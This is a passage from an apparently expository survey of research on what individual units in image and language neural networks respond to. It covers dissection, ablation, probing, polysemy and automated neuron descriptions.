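| All, out of the layer's units | 57 of 96 | 126 of 256 | 247 of 384 | 258 of 384 | 194 of 256 |

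In the first layer, raters accepted 37 percent of Network Dissection's labels for these units and 82 percent of the human descriptions. In the fifth layer, they accepted 71 percent of the labels and 91 percent of the descriptions.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, counted the concepts that units match in a larger network, VGG-16. They replaced the human labels with a second network that outlines 1,825 concepts, and marked the top 1 percent of positions instead of the top 0.5 percent. The 512 units of the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Two layers earlier, the units matched fewer kinds of object (28) but slightly more parts (25). These figures count distinct concepts, and several units may match the same one.

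One VGG-16 unit responds to airplanes, although the network was trained to label 365 kinds of scene. Five of these, such as "runway" and "hangar", relate to aviation, but their pictures don't always contain an airplane. Bau and colleagues tested the unit on ImageNet, which has two airplane classes, airliners and warplanes. A threshold on the unit's activation separated these from the other classes with a balanced accuracy of 85.6 percent, the average of the accuracy on airplanes and the accuracy on everything else. Airplanes are rare in ImageNet, so, as with the informedness of the Monarch butterfly unit, a high score doesn't mean that most images above the threshold show an airplane. If both accuracies were 85.6 percent, only about 1 in 85 would. The test also groups airliners and warplanes together, so it doesn't show whether the unit responds equally to both.

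The training task affects which detectors appear. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* reports that self-supervised networks have many texture detectors and few object detectors, and that a network trained to colour in black-and-white photographs has almost no colour detectors.

The same paper tracked units in an ImageNet network as it was retrained to classify scenes. In the last convolutional layer, 139 of 256 units kept responding to the same concept. One unit switched from white dogs to waterfalls, and two other dog units came to respond to horses and cows. Among the 117 units that changed, the old and new concepts were similar in shape for 47, in texture for 31 and in colour for 18, but were similar kinds of object for only 13. A unit that appears to detect dogs may therefore depend on a shape or a white texture that dogs happen to have, which further training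 can reuse to detect something else.

### What mixing the units proves

So many units may match concepts because most directions in a layer do, or because training aligns concepts with individual units in particular. Bau and colleagues tested these explanations by applying a random rotation to the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so that each resulting value was a mixture of all the units. The network's outputs stay exactly the same if the next step undoes the rotation.

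After the rotation, the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80 percent. With partial rotations, the number fell gradually as the rotation increased. This rules out the first explanation, at least for AlexNet and the concepts in Broden, because units match concepts far more often than typical directions do.

A network can be just as accurate without interpretable units, because the rotation need not change its outputs. The extended paper also tested whether later layers are harder to train on mixed units. The researchers froze the lower part of a network and retrained the upper layers from scratch, once on the original activations and once on rotated ones. Accuracy was 51.9 percent with the original activations and 51.7 percent with the rotated ones.

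However, the test compares units only with random directions. Every unit is a direction, so the best direction for "dog" must match dogs at least as well as the best unit does, and it may match them much better. A concept that no unit detects may also have a good direction. The test therefore gives a reason to examine units first, but not to ignore other directions.

It also helps explain why Szegedy and colleagues saw no difference between units and random directions when they judged the top images by eye. In the rotated AlexNet, the top images for one mixture consistently showed heads, and its difference from the original head unit appeared only over the whole dataset, where the mixture scored lower.

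Batch normalisation had a similar effect to rotation. It raised AlexNet's accuracy from 50.0 to 50.5 percent but considerably reduced the number of interpretable units. The researchers suspect that batch normalisation makes the activations easier to rotate during training.

### Parts, faces and written words

Units selective for single classes occur mostly in late layers. Rafegas and colleagues applied their class selectivity index, which counts the classes among a unit's top 100 images, to VGG-M, a network with five convolutional layers trained on ImageNet. In the third layer, about 5 percent of units were quite selective. In the fifth, more than half had an index above 0.6, meaning their top images came from at most about 40 of the thousand classes. For 20 percent of the units, the top images came from fewer than 20 classes. The share of colour-selective units fell from 40 percent in the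 first layer to around 20 percent in the deeper ones.

Rafegas and colleagues also found units that respond to dog faces in the fifth layer. Their index doesn't measure the selectivity of these units well, because it is low when the images that activate a unit most strongly show many breeds.

A high index can also be misleading about what a unit detects. One second-layer unit was highly selective for digital clocks, but units in that layer receive input from only a 27 by 27 pixel patch of the image. This unit probably responds to something like a glowing stroke, which few other classes have.

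Many of the best-known units in image networks represent parts or broad categories rather than single classes. The dog-head units that Olah and colleagues traced in InceptionV1 respond to a part that all breeds share. In a GoogLeNet trained on scenes, one unit fires on both horses and dogs. In 2021, Goh and colleagues described units in CLIP that respond to the same subject in different forms. One fired for photographs of spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. These look nothing alike, and no ordinary category of objects contains them all.

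### Coat types instead of dogs

Since 2025, several methods have described units in finer detail, though not necessarily more accurately. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a unit in a vision transformer as responding to a "short dense coat", where older methods labelled it "dog". The method takes the 20 images that activate a unit most, crops them to the region where it fires, and sorts the crops into groups. A model that compares images with text then picks the best phrases for each group from a fixed list.

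The new step is to test each phrase on generated images. An image generator draws pictures from the phrase, and the researchers count how many activate the unit more strongly than 99 percent of ordinary images. For one unit in ResNet-18, the top images had suggested both "curly dense coat" and "small round beards". The unit passed the threshold for 98 percent of the generated coat images but only 26 percent of the beard images, so the second phrase was probably wrong.

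This check is a form of recall, so it doesn't detect labels that are too narrow. If the generated images of a "short dense coat" all show dogs, a unit that responds to every dog will pass. Showing that the coat matters would require pictures of long-haired dogs, which should activate the unit less, and of other animals with short dense coats, which should still activate it.

On average, 86 percent of the images generated from Ji and colleagues' descriptions of ResNet-50 units activated the unit described, compared with 58 percent for the best earlier method. Part of that lead comes from a checking step that discards descriptions that do badly on the same test. Without that step, the figure was 73 percent.

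### One bird unit at several levels

*Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) lets the user choose the level of description. Its method extends Network Dissection in three ways. A segmentation model outlines any concept the user types in, so nobody has to label pixels by hand. A description can combine up to three concepts with "and", "or" and "and not", as in "(cat and white) or dog". Each unit gets five descriptions, one for each of five ranges of activation from weak to strong.

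They applied it to a ResNet-50 trained to recognise bird species. To describe one unit, they first allowed only species, colours and shapes, then only bird parts, and then all of these together. All three lists gave a sensible description. The combined list fitted best, but the separate lists showed that the unit responds to particular species and colours of bird, and to particular parts of those birds within the picture. There may be no single level that the unit represents when the same activations fit a species, a colour and a part.

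La Rosa and Gilpin also compared their descriptions with those from a segmentation model whose fixed vocabulary often had no term more specific than "bird" or "animal". The table gives averages over 2,048 units for the strongest range of activations, measured in pixels.

| Descriptions | Precision | Recall | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed vocabulary, often "bird" or "animal" | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
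| Chosen vocabulary, with species, colours and parts | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

The broad descriptions covered two thirds of the area where the units fired, but the units fired on only 3 percent of the area the descriptions covered. The finer descriptions fitted better overall but still missed about four fifths of the area where the units were most active.

People did not notice that the label "bird" was too broad. In a study, 100 participants rated broad descriptions higher on average than finer ones for matching the highlighted regions (3.83 against 3.32 out of 5). The finer descriptions scored clearly higher only on relevance to the task of telling species apart (4.30 against 2.59). Someone looking at a highlighted bird has no reason to reject the label "bird", because the picture doesn't show the birds that leave the unit inactive.

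### Splitting a mixed unit

A unit that responds to several unrelated things needs more than a better name. Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, replace such a unit with several subunits whose activations add up exactly to the original. Before any nonlinear step, the activation of a unit is a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations $q_j$ plus a constant:

$$a = \sum_j W_j q_j + b$$

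For each of the inputs that activate the unit most, the method lists the contributions $W_j q_j$. If dogs and violins activate the unit through different units in the previous layer, their lists differ, and a clustering algorithm puts them in separate groups. Each group gets its own subunit. A weight that matters mainly for dogs goes to the dog subunit, and weights that don't clearly belong to any group are split equally among the subunits. The subunits' weights and constants sum to $W_j$ and $b$, so the rest of the network receives the same number as before.

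Bağcı and colleagues tested this on the last layer of DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels. A score for how similar the images that most activate a unit are rose from 36 for the original units to 65 for the subunits. Another score, for how well a one-concept description predicts a unit's activation over all test images, rose from 10 to 34. The network's accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 84.3 percent. Most of the sparse autoencoders they compared lowered accuracy by one to seven points, because sparse autoencoders only approximate the original activations.

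The subunits show how a mixed response arises, but not that the network keeps the parts separate. The next layer receives only their sum, so this unit's output alone doesn't distinguish a dog from a violin. A successful split also doesn't prove that the original unit was polysemantic. If beagles and poodles activated a general dog unit through different units in the previous layer, the method could split that unit by breed. Bağcı and colleagues acknowledge that because the method splits every unit separately, subunits of different units may represent the same thing.

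### Removing selective units

The simplest way to find out whether a unit matters is to ablate it, or switch it off, and see what the network can no longer do. Morcos and colleagues ablated units in three networks: a small one for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. They set one unit at a time to zero, measured how much the error on test images rose, and compared this increase with the unit's class selectivity index.

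If selective units were especially important, removing them should do more harm than removing other units. In the digit network, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the harm from removing it was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less harm. This negative relation came mostly from the early layers, and there was no relation in later layers. In the ImageNet network, too, removing selective units did no more harm than removing others.

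The researchers had another reason to doubt the importance of single units. Among 200 networks with the same design and training data, the five that did best on new images were less affected by the loss of units than the five that did worst. The researchers suggested that highly selective units might even be harmful, and that studying them could be misleading. But they had measured selectivity only for whole classes, and said the result might not hold for features such as fur or wheels.

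Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that accuracy averaged over all classes hides the damage from removing a unit. When they removed a unit that responds to beds from an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent. But accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. With 365 equally common classes, a loss of 50 points in one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.14 points.

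For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing that unit alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Some of these drops could be due to chance, since the largest of 365 changes will usually be large and each class had only 200 test images. Zhou and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with random directions instead of units. The largest drops were smaller for random directions, so the units are more specialised than typical directions.

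The two studies' findings are consistent. Zhou and colleagues also found that removing more selective units reduced overall accuracy less, but it did more harm to the worst-affected class. These units seemed unimportant when judged by overall accuracy because their effect was concentrated in particular classes.

### Why damage to a class does not show detection of it

Removing a unit can ruin a network's recognition of a class even if the unit doesn't detect that class specifically. In Bau and colleagues' VGG-16 experiment, the four units whose removal most hurt the recognition of ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, trees and houses, so a picture of an alpine village could activate all four.

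Removing these units together lowered the network's balanced accuracy on ski resorts from 81.4 to 64.0 percent. Removing the 20 most important units lowered it to 53.5 percent, where guessing would give 50. Overall accuracy on the 365 classes fell by less than one point. Keeping only those 20 units and removing the other 492 still gave 77.7 percent accuracy on ski resorts. The researchers chose the units using training images and measured the effects of removal on new images, so the result can't be explained by picking units that seemed important by chance. The other classes showed the same pattern.

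An ablation study can find that removing a unit hurts accuracy on only one dog breed, even if the unit responds equally to every breed, because the network chooses the class with the highest score. Suppose a dog unit adds 2 to the score of every breed. A photograph of a husky scores 6 for "husky" and 5 for "wolf", and a photograph of a beagle scores 8 for "beagle" and at most 3 for anything that isn't a dog. Without the unit, the husky's score falls to 4 and the network labels it a wolf. The beagle's score falls to 6, which is still the highest, so the network labels it correctly.

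A unit's selectivity gives some information about which class will lose the most accuracy when the unit is removed. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict that class from the unit's selectivity for each class. On networks not used to train the classifier, it was right for 38 percent of units, which is far better than guessing among 365 classes.

A unit can also detect something specific without being necessary. If two units both detect beagles, removing either one may change nothing. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that some features were present in several units, and that the network still worked when one of those units was removed. It also found units that mattered for recognizing most classes, units that mattered for only a few, and units that didn't seem to matter at all.

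An ablation comes closer to testing whether a unit detects a property when it measures the effect on recognizing that property. In Ji and colleagues' ResNet-50, removing a unit that responds to cats' eyes mainly lowered accuracy on various kinds of cat. This is consistent with the unit detecting a feature that cats share, but the test measured recognition of cat classes rather than of eyes.

Networks that generate images allow a more direct test, because the effects of changing a unit are visible in the image. Bau and colleagues removed 20 tree units from a network that draws outdoor scenes with churches. More than half of the tree area vanished, and the network drew the parts of buildings that the trees had hidden. Switching on 20 door units added doors to buildings, but not to trees or the sky. However, units in a generator help to produce trees rather than respond to them, so the test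 doesn't carry over directly to classifiers.

### Training networks to be less selective

Ablation has a further limit, which Leavitt and Morcos pointed out. It removes a unit from a network that grew up with it, so the result shows what that network relies on and not whether it had to develop selective units in the first place. To test the second question, they changed the training. They added a term to the quantity that training reduces:

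$$\text{loss} = \text{cross-entropy} - \alpha \cdot (\text{mean class selectivity index})$$

A positive $\alpha$ rewards selective units and a negative one penalises them. The term applied to all convolutional layers. For each setting, the researchers trained 20 networks from different random starts.

In ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, less selectivity was better up to a point:

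| $\alpha$ | Mean selectivity index | Preferred class against the average of the others | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 2.1 times | 51.6% |
| −1 | 0.22 | 1.6 times | 53.6% |
| −3 | 0.12 | 1.3 times | about the same as with 0 |

The third column gives the response of a unit with each index value. Penalties stronger than these reduced accuracy. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity did not improve accuracy, but the index could be cut by a factor of 2.5 without lowering it. Cutting the index by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by around 2 points. In a version of VGG-16, a tenfold cut lowered accuracy by about 1 point.

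Rewarding selectivity harmed all three networks. In ResNet-18, even the smallest reward tested lowered accuracy, and with $\alpha = 5$ it fell to about 25 percent. The harm was not caused by units falling silent for most images, an easy way to get a high selectivity index.

These results are compatible with the findings about the bed unit and the waterfall unit. A network that has developed a waterfall unit depends on it, but a network trained under a penalty can learn to work without such units. The results also reveal little about how broad units compare with specific ones, because the class selectivity index is high for both dog units and beagle units, and the penalty therefore discourages both. The penalty may have less effect on units for edges or textures that occur in many classes. Leavitt and Morcos cite a 2018 study by Ukita in which removing units selective for the orientation of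 edges did more harm than removing less selective ones.

The penalty might also have moved selectivity out of single units without reducing it, as a rotation does. Leavitt and Morcos checked this by searching each layer for the mixture of units with the highest class selectivity. In most layers this maximum fell as the penalty grew, so the selectivity had not simply moved into mixtures of units. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the most selective mixtures stayed almost as selective as in ordinary networks, even when single units had lost much of their preference for particular classes.

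## What single units in language models respond to

Beagles are dogs and dogs are animals, so one can place a unit in an image network on a single scale from specific to broad. Text has several such scales at once. Suppose a unit fires on the word "bank" in "the bank approved the loan". It could respond to any of these properties:

| Property | Would also fire on | Would not fire on |
|---|---|---|
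| The token "bank" | the bank of a river | "lender" |
| One sense of the word | "lender" | the bank of a river |
| The topic of finance | "interest rate" | the bank of a river |
| English text | "the cat slept" | "la banque" |
| A grammatical role, here the subject | "cat" in "the cat slept" | "bank" in "she robbed the bank" |

A unit for the token "bank" is broader than a unit for the word's financial sense because it also responds to the bank of a river, and narrower because it does not respond to "lender". Calling either unit "specific" means little without saying what it is specific to.

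A unit's response to a token also depends on the preceding text. Attention layers copy information from earlier tokens to the current position, so the unit's input combines information about the current token and its context. One unit in the language model Pythia-1B fires on the word "return" in Go code but not in code written in other programming languages. A list of the tokens that activate this unit would include "return" but would not show that the unit responds to it only in Go.

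### The sentiment unit

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) gave an early example of a unit that responds to a broad property. They trained a network to predict the next byte of 82 million Amazon reviews, without labels showing which reviews were positive. The network had 4,096 units and updated their activations after every byte.

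They then trained a simple classifier on these activations to separate positive from negative reviews, and found that it relied mostly on one unit. A threshold on this unit alone classified 92.30 percent of IMDB film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88 percent for a classifier using all 4,096 units. Within a review, the unit's activation rose and fell with the tone of the passage.

The small gap doesn't prove that the other units carry no information about sentiment, because they could repeat what this unit carries. Fixing the unit's activation while the network generates text gives better evidence that the network uses it. With the activation fixed at 1, the network produced praise for trousers and hammocks, and at −1 it produced complaints with an occasional positive sentence. The unit is therefore specific to sentiment but not to a subject, at least within reviews, the only kind of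 text in the experiment.

### Probes limited to a few units

Radford and colleagues came across their unit while inspecting a classifier. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, searched for such units systematically. They used probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from a layer's activations, and allowed each probe only $k$ units. The probe predicts that the property is present if

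$$b + \sum_{j \in S} w_j a_j > 0, \qquad |S| \le k$$

where $a_j$ is the activation of unit $j$, $S$ is the chosen set of units, and training sets the weights $w_j$ and the constant $b$.

Choosing $S$ is the hard part because there are so many possible sets. The 8,192 MLP units in one layer of Pythia-1B form more than 33 million pairs alone. Gurnee and colleagues first discarded units whose average activation was similar with and without the property. For small $k$, they could then find the best set exactly. For larger $k$, they trained a probe on many units, kept the units with the largest weights, and repeated this with fewer units each time.

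They did this for more than 100 properties in seven Pythia models, with $k$ from 256 down to 1, and measured the F1 score on new text. A high score at $k=1$ means that a single unit tracks the property, while a score that is low at $k=1$ but high at $k=3$ means that the information is in a combination of units.

A probe may need several units for different reasons. A probe for athletes might need them because each unit covers one sport, so only one fires for any given athlete. A probe for living female footballers might need one unit for being alive, one for gender and one for football, all firing together. Or the property may be spread over units that each respond to many unrelated things. The curve of scores against $k$ looks much the same in all three cases, so researchers have to examine how the chosen units respond to other text to tell the cases apart.

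### French has a unit, "social security" has several

Gurnee and colleagues found units that track the language or type of a document, mostly in the middle layers. They identified these units by averaging activations over whole passages. An average can't distinguish a unit that responds to all French text from one that responds only to French nouns, so they also recorded the activation on every token. One unit fired on nearly all tokens in French passages and on few elsewhere. Other units did the same for Go code and patent documents.

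The French unit also fires on French names in English text, and many of the code units don't fire inside comments, which programmers write in ordinary language. "French" and "code" are therefore close but inexact descriptions of what these units respond to. Gurnee and colleagues considered the units monosemantic but said that proving it would be extremely difficult, because a rare second trigger could be anywhere in billions of tokens.

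In the smallest model, setting a single French unit to zero raised the model's prediction error on French text by an average of 8 percent and barely changed it on text in other languages. In the largest model, which has about 524,000 units compared with 12,000 in the smallest, the same experiment raised the error by only 0.2 percent. A unit can therefore clearly track a language even when the model barely depends on that unit. Sparse autoencoder latents can also be language-specific. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) describes 540 such latents for 15 languages in Llama 3.2 1B.

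The result was different for compound words such as "social security", which means something that neither word means alone. The researchers looked for units that fire on the pair but not on either word in other pairs. For 21 such compounds, they found many units that looked almost perfect on the probing data. On a wider range of text, the same units fired on many different unrelated phrases. For one unit, 16 of the 20 examples that activated it most strongly in 10 billion tokens were fragments of German words beginning with "Schönhe".

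Adding the outputs of three of these units nevertheless separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else. Suppose each unit outputs 1 for "social security", 2 for one other phrase that differs from unit to unit, and 0 for everything else. No threshold on a single unit can isolate "social security", because the other phrase activates that unit more strongly. But the sum is 3 for "social security" and at most 2 for anything else, so a threshold of 2.5 separates them.

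Precision and recall can suggest whether a unit is broader or narrower than the property being probed. One unit in the largest model had high recall but low precision for passive verbs, because it fired on all of them and also on neighbouring prepositions and some past participles. Another had high precision but low recall for verbs in general, because it responded to most verbs but not to passive ones. Low precision can also mean that a unit has unrelated triggers, as the compound-word units do, so low precision alone doesn't show that a unit responds to a broader category.

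The probe's labels can also mislead. Several units seemed to respond to athletes in a particular sport. Average activations over the whole vocabulary showed that most of these units responded to the sport in general, including its athletes, while the supposed hockey unit seemed to respond to Canada.

### The form of a word and its senses

A unit that fires for both a bank that lends money and the bank of a river may simply respond to the word "bank", even though it appears to respond to two unrelated things. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy*, measured how often this happens for 407 nouns and verbs, each with two clearly different senses. They used sentences from a collection in which people had marked the sense of every word.

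They compared pairs of sentences in which the target words had the same form or a different one, and the same meaning or a different one. For each pair, they measured how similar the MLP activations were at the target word. In all nine models, with 110 million to 70 billion parameters, two senses of one word produced more similar activations than two synonyms did. The researchers summarise this as a ratio:

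$$R = \frac{\text{same word, other sense} \;-\; \text{other word, same sense}}{\text{same word, same sense} \;-\; \text{other word, other sense}}$$

Each term is an average similarity. If form contributes $F$ to the similarity and meaning contributes $M$, and the two add up, then $R = (F-M)/(F+M)$. In GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, $R$ falls from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last. Form therefore contributes about 6.7 times as much as meaning in the first layer and about 1.8 times as much in the last.

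Ait Hou and Hwa argue that the model does more than inherit this pattern from its input. The evidence for this is thin because $R$ is already 0.71 for the lists of numbers that represent tokens before the first layer. The results fit a model that starts with word forms and gradually adds meaning while keeping the form.

A word's form detectors are the 50 or so individual units that fired most consistently for that word and most differently for other words. A unit's score for separating the word's two senses is the difference between its mean activations for them, divided by the standard deviation within a sense. Units scoring below 0.5 count as sense-blind, and those above 2 count as sense-selective. In GPT-2, 67.3 percent of form detectors were sense-blind and 0.1 percent were sense-selective.

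The second figure is partly a result of the procedure. A unit that fires for only one sense of "bank" does not fire consistently for the word, so it is unlikely to qualify as a form detector. The first figure may be too low because, with about ten sentences per sense, a unit that carries no information about the sense would fall below 0.5 only about 70 percent of the time. The figures are therefore compatible with nearly all form detectors carrying no information about sense.

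Sense-selective units are also rare among all units, making up less than 1 percent of every layer in GPT-2. The share is just as low in BERT, which uses the words on both sides. This suggests that the units aren't rare in GPT-2 simply because it processes text from left to right and so reaches "bank" before "river" in "the bank of the river".

Ait Hou and Hwa trained probes on groups of units to predict the sense of a word. Probes on sense-selective units were 91.1 percent accurate, compared with 68.9 percent for random units and 41.9 percent for sense-blind units. Probes on each group identified the word itself about 85 percent of the time. If the same sentences were used to select and test the units, the gap in sense accuracy is probably exaggerated. In a separate test on 20 ambiguous words from Wikipedia, accuracy was 89.8 percent for selective units, 88.3 percent for all units together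 and 83.6 percent for blind units. Guessing the most common sense may explain some of the blind units' accuracy, but units that seem blind individually may also carry some information about the sense when combined.

The researchers also ablated units in GPT-2 by replacing their activations with an average value. They did this for 53 words, with 142 units in each group. The table gives the change in perplexity, which is higher when the model predicts the text worse.

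| Test sentences | Without units selective for sense A | Without units selective for sense B | Without sense-blind units | Without random units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With sense A | +0.55 | +0.10 | −0.07 | −0.64 |
| With sense B | −0.10 | +2.62 | +0.17 | −0.32 |
| Gap between the two | 0.66 | 2.52 | 0.24 | 0.32 |

Averaged over the two senses, the gap is 6.6 times as large for selective units as for blind ones. Most of that difference comes from sense B. For sense A, ablating random units changed perplexity more than ablating selective units did, but in the opposite direction. The result is clearer for a second measure, how often GPT-2 favoured words that fit the right sense. It did so 73 percent of the time, and this fell by 8 points when the selective units were ablated and by less than 1 point when the blind ones were.

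A typical measure of polysemanticity collects the inputs that activate a unit and checks whether their meanings are similar. If a unit responds to the word "bank" in texts about both loans and riversides, the measure mistakenly counts it as polysemantic because the meanings differ, although one property, the word itself, explains both responses. Shone and Dunlap's "John" unit is similar, except that the inputs that activate it are followed by the same word.

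Among units flagged as polysemantic, about 57 percent of the pairs of activating inputs shared a word form, partly because the dataset consists of ambiguous words. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected the scores for units that detect word forms, only about 10 percent of the flagged units in GPT-2 were no longer flagged. Word forms therefore explain some apparent polysemanticity, but not the German fragments that activate a compound-word unit.

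"Sense-blind" is also a broad category. It includes a sparse autoencoder latent that fires on 47.5 percent of all inputs and fails to distinguish the senses of 232 words. Ait Hou and Hwa interpret this latent as representing word form, but because it fires on almost half of all inputs, its firing gives very little information about which word is present.

### A coherent list that doesn't carry over

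The BERT unit whose strongest examples were about songs on one website and dated events on another is the standard example of why a unit should not be named from a short list. To test whether such units track anything general, Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether each word became steadily more common or steadily rarer in sentences that activated a unit more strongly. It did for 27 percent of unit-word pairs in novels and 23 percent in Wikipedia passages, but only about 6 percent showed the same trend in both. If the trends in the two collections were unrelated, about 3 percent would match by chance, so the units do track some general meaning, but much less than either collection alone suggests.

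The result may not apply equally to MLP units. The 768 "units" in that study were the outputs of BERT's final layer, which, unlike MLP units, have no activation function applied to each number separately. Gurnee and colleagues point out that without such a function, there is little reason for a property to line up with one number rather than a mixture of them. That would explain why random directions in BERT looked just as coherent as its units.

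### Testing descriptions of 300,000 units

In 2023, a team at OpenAI had GPT-4 write a short description of each of the roughly 300,000 MLP units in GPT-2 XL. The team's paper, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, calls the descriptions imperfect and gives each a score. GPT-4 uses the description to predict the unit's activation on each token of ten passages, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

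Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, examined 300 descriptions of units, all with scores of at least 0.8. Only 0.6 percent of units had descriptions that scored this high. For each description, they had a language model list 20 words or phrases that fit it and put them into sentences. They also searched a large collection of text for strings that activated the unit, and checked whether those strings fit the description.

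The units fired on 64 percent of the strings that matched their descriptions, and only 50 percent of the strings they fired on were matches. A unit for "color-related words" fired on "violet" and "pink" but not on "magenta". A unit for "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" in the middle of a sentence but not on "Thursday" at the start of another, possibly because of the context rather than the day.

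This test is strict because it counts any activation above zero as firing, so a unit that responds strongly to weekdays and faintly to a few other things would do badly. But the missed weekdays and colours are a problem at any threshold, and they show that a description can be too broad even when its score is high.

Huang and colleagues then tested whether the descriptions identify units that the model uses. They gave the model prompts such as "The year after 2023 is" and replaced the activations of certain units with those from a prompt about the year 2000. If these units carry the year, the answer should change to 2001. For most tasks, choosing units by their descriptions worked no better than choosing them at random. Choosing units whose activations followed the relevant tokens worked much better, but it still required hundreds of units, and replacing the activation of any single unit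 did not change the model's behaviour.

In later work on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Arora and colleagues traced which units contribute to answers about state capitals, such as Austin for a question about the state containing Dallas. Scaling the activation of one unit changed the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of their 50 questions. The unit's description was "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals". That correctly describes where the unit fires but leaves out its effect, which is to push the model towards naming a capital.

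### Better descriptions and doubtful scores

That description came from *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, in which Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained a model to describe every unit in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. On automated tests, its descriptions were about as good as a human expert's. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) found that descriptions of sparse autoencoder latents, like those of units in image networks, were often too specific when based only on the examples that produced the strongest activations. Descriptions based on examples from the whole range of activations covered more cases but were sometimes too broad to be useful.

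One remedy is to test for the two errors separately, as *Semantic Regexes* (2025) does. It generates text from a description and checks whether the text activates the feature, which exposes descriptions that are too broad. It also checks whether the description matches known activating examples, which exposes descriptions that are too narrow. Another remedy is to allow several descriptions per unit, as *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) does. *NeuronScope* (2026) also counts how many distinct concepts a unit has.

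A high score can also come from a flaw in the test. In a common test called fuzzing, a language model reads a description and a passage with some tokens marked, then judges whether the marked tokens fit the description. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) found that the wrong examples had more marks than the right ones in a large public set of these tests for GPT-2 latents. A rule that only counted marks, and was given the number in the wrong examples, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the descriptions.

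The older OpenAI scores have a similar weakness. On 400 units of GPT-2 XL, the correlation between the activations GPT-4 predicted from descriptions of the units and the real activations averaged 0.160. The files list each unit's five most strongly activating passages first, and predicting high activation for those five without using any description gave a correlation of 0.227.

The descriptions still have some value. When Chen gave another model the descriptions of the same 400 units, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.197, which fell to 0.017 when the descriptions were shuffled among units. Removing the telltale marks from the fuzzing tests barely changed one language model's accuracy, so that model had apparently not relied on them. Chen concludes that we can learn little about a description from the level of its score, but does not show that published rankings are wrong.

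### Units compared with sparse autoencoder latents

Most direct comparisons find latents easier to interpret than units. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a study of Claude 3 Sonnet, compared 100 random MLP units with 100 random latents and found that descriptions predicted the latents' activations significantly better than the units', and that the latents were also more specific. Paulo and colleagues found the same in open models. This could be partly because latents are rarely active, which makes them easier to describe. Keeping only the most active units on each token raised the units' scores, but they remained well below the latents'.

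Latents are not always easy to interpret either. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), people had to pick out the one example that didn't belong with the others. They succeeded 65 percent of the time, where guessing would give 20 percent, but for about one latent in seven their accuracy was below 30 percent.

Units do better when judged by how few of them a task requires. Arora and colleagues looked for the smallest set of parts that Llama 3.1 8B needs to make verbs agree with their subjects. About 200 MLP units were enough for nearly normal performance, which is similar to the number of latents needed. Many earlier comparisons had used the MLP's output, after the layer has mixed its units together. With one common selection method, using the output required about 100 times as many parts.

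This doesn't contradict the description tests, because a unit can be important for a task and still be hard to describe. For the question about Dallas, Arora and colleagues found 257 important units and hand-picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. They think the main things still missing are better descriptions and ways of grouping units. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) warn that differences in aims and test conditions make it harder to judge how well sparse autoencoders work.

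*Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) builds features by dividing MLP activations into groups of units that act together. These groups matched sparse autoencoders on interpretability tests. Training can make single units easier to describe. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) examined a small transformer for Python code, trained with most of its weights forced to zero. Descriptions of its units passed 75 percent of checks against new prompts, and the units separated categories of code far more sharply than the study's latents separated theirs. But the latents came from a different kind of model, so the comparison doesn't show that units in ordinary language models would do as well.

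## How to tell a property from what usually occurs with it

Gurnee and colleagues' hockey unit seemed to respond to Canada. Hockey and Canada appear together in text, so a search for units that separate hockey players from other people will also find units for Canada. The same problem affects any comparison between inputs that have a property and inputs that lack it, because the two groups also differ in other ways. A unit that separates them may respond to a broader category, such as "dog" when the property is "Labrador", or to something that often occurs with the property, such as grass.

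### Subtracting two averages

One simple way to find a direction for a property is to average the activations of inputs that have it and subtract the average for inputs that don't. Suppose a layer represents "dog" along a direction $d$ and each breed along its own direction, $l$ for Labradors and $p$ for poodles. These directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. A photograph of a Labrador then has the activation $d + l$, a photograph of a poodle has $d + p$, and a photograph of a car has no component along any of the three directions.

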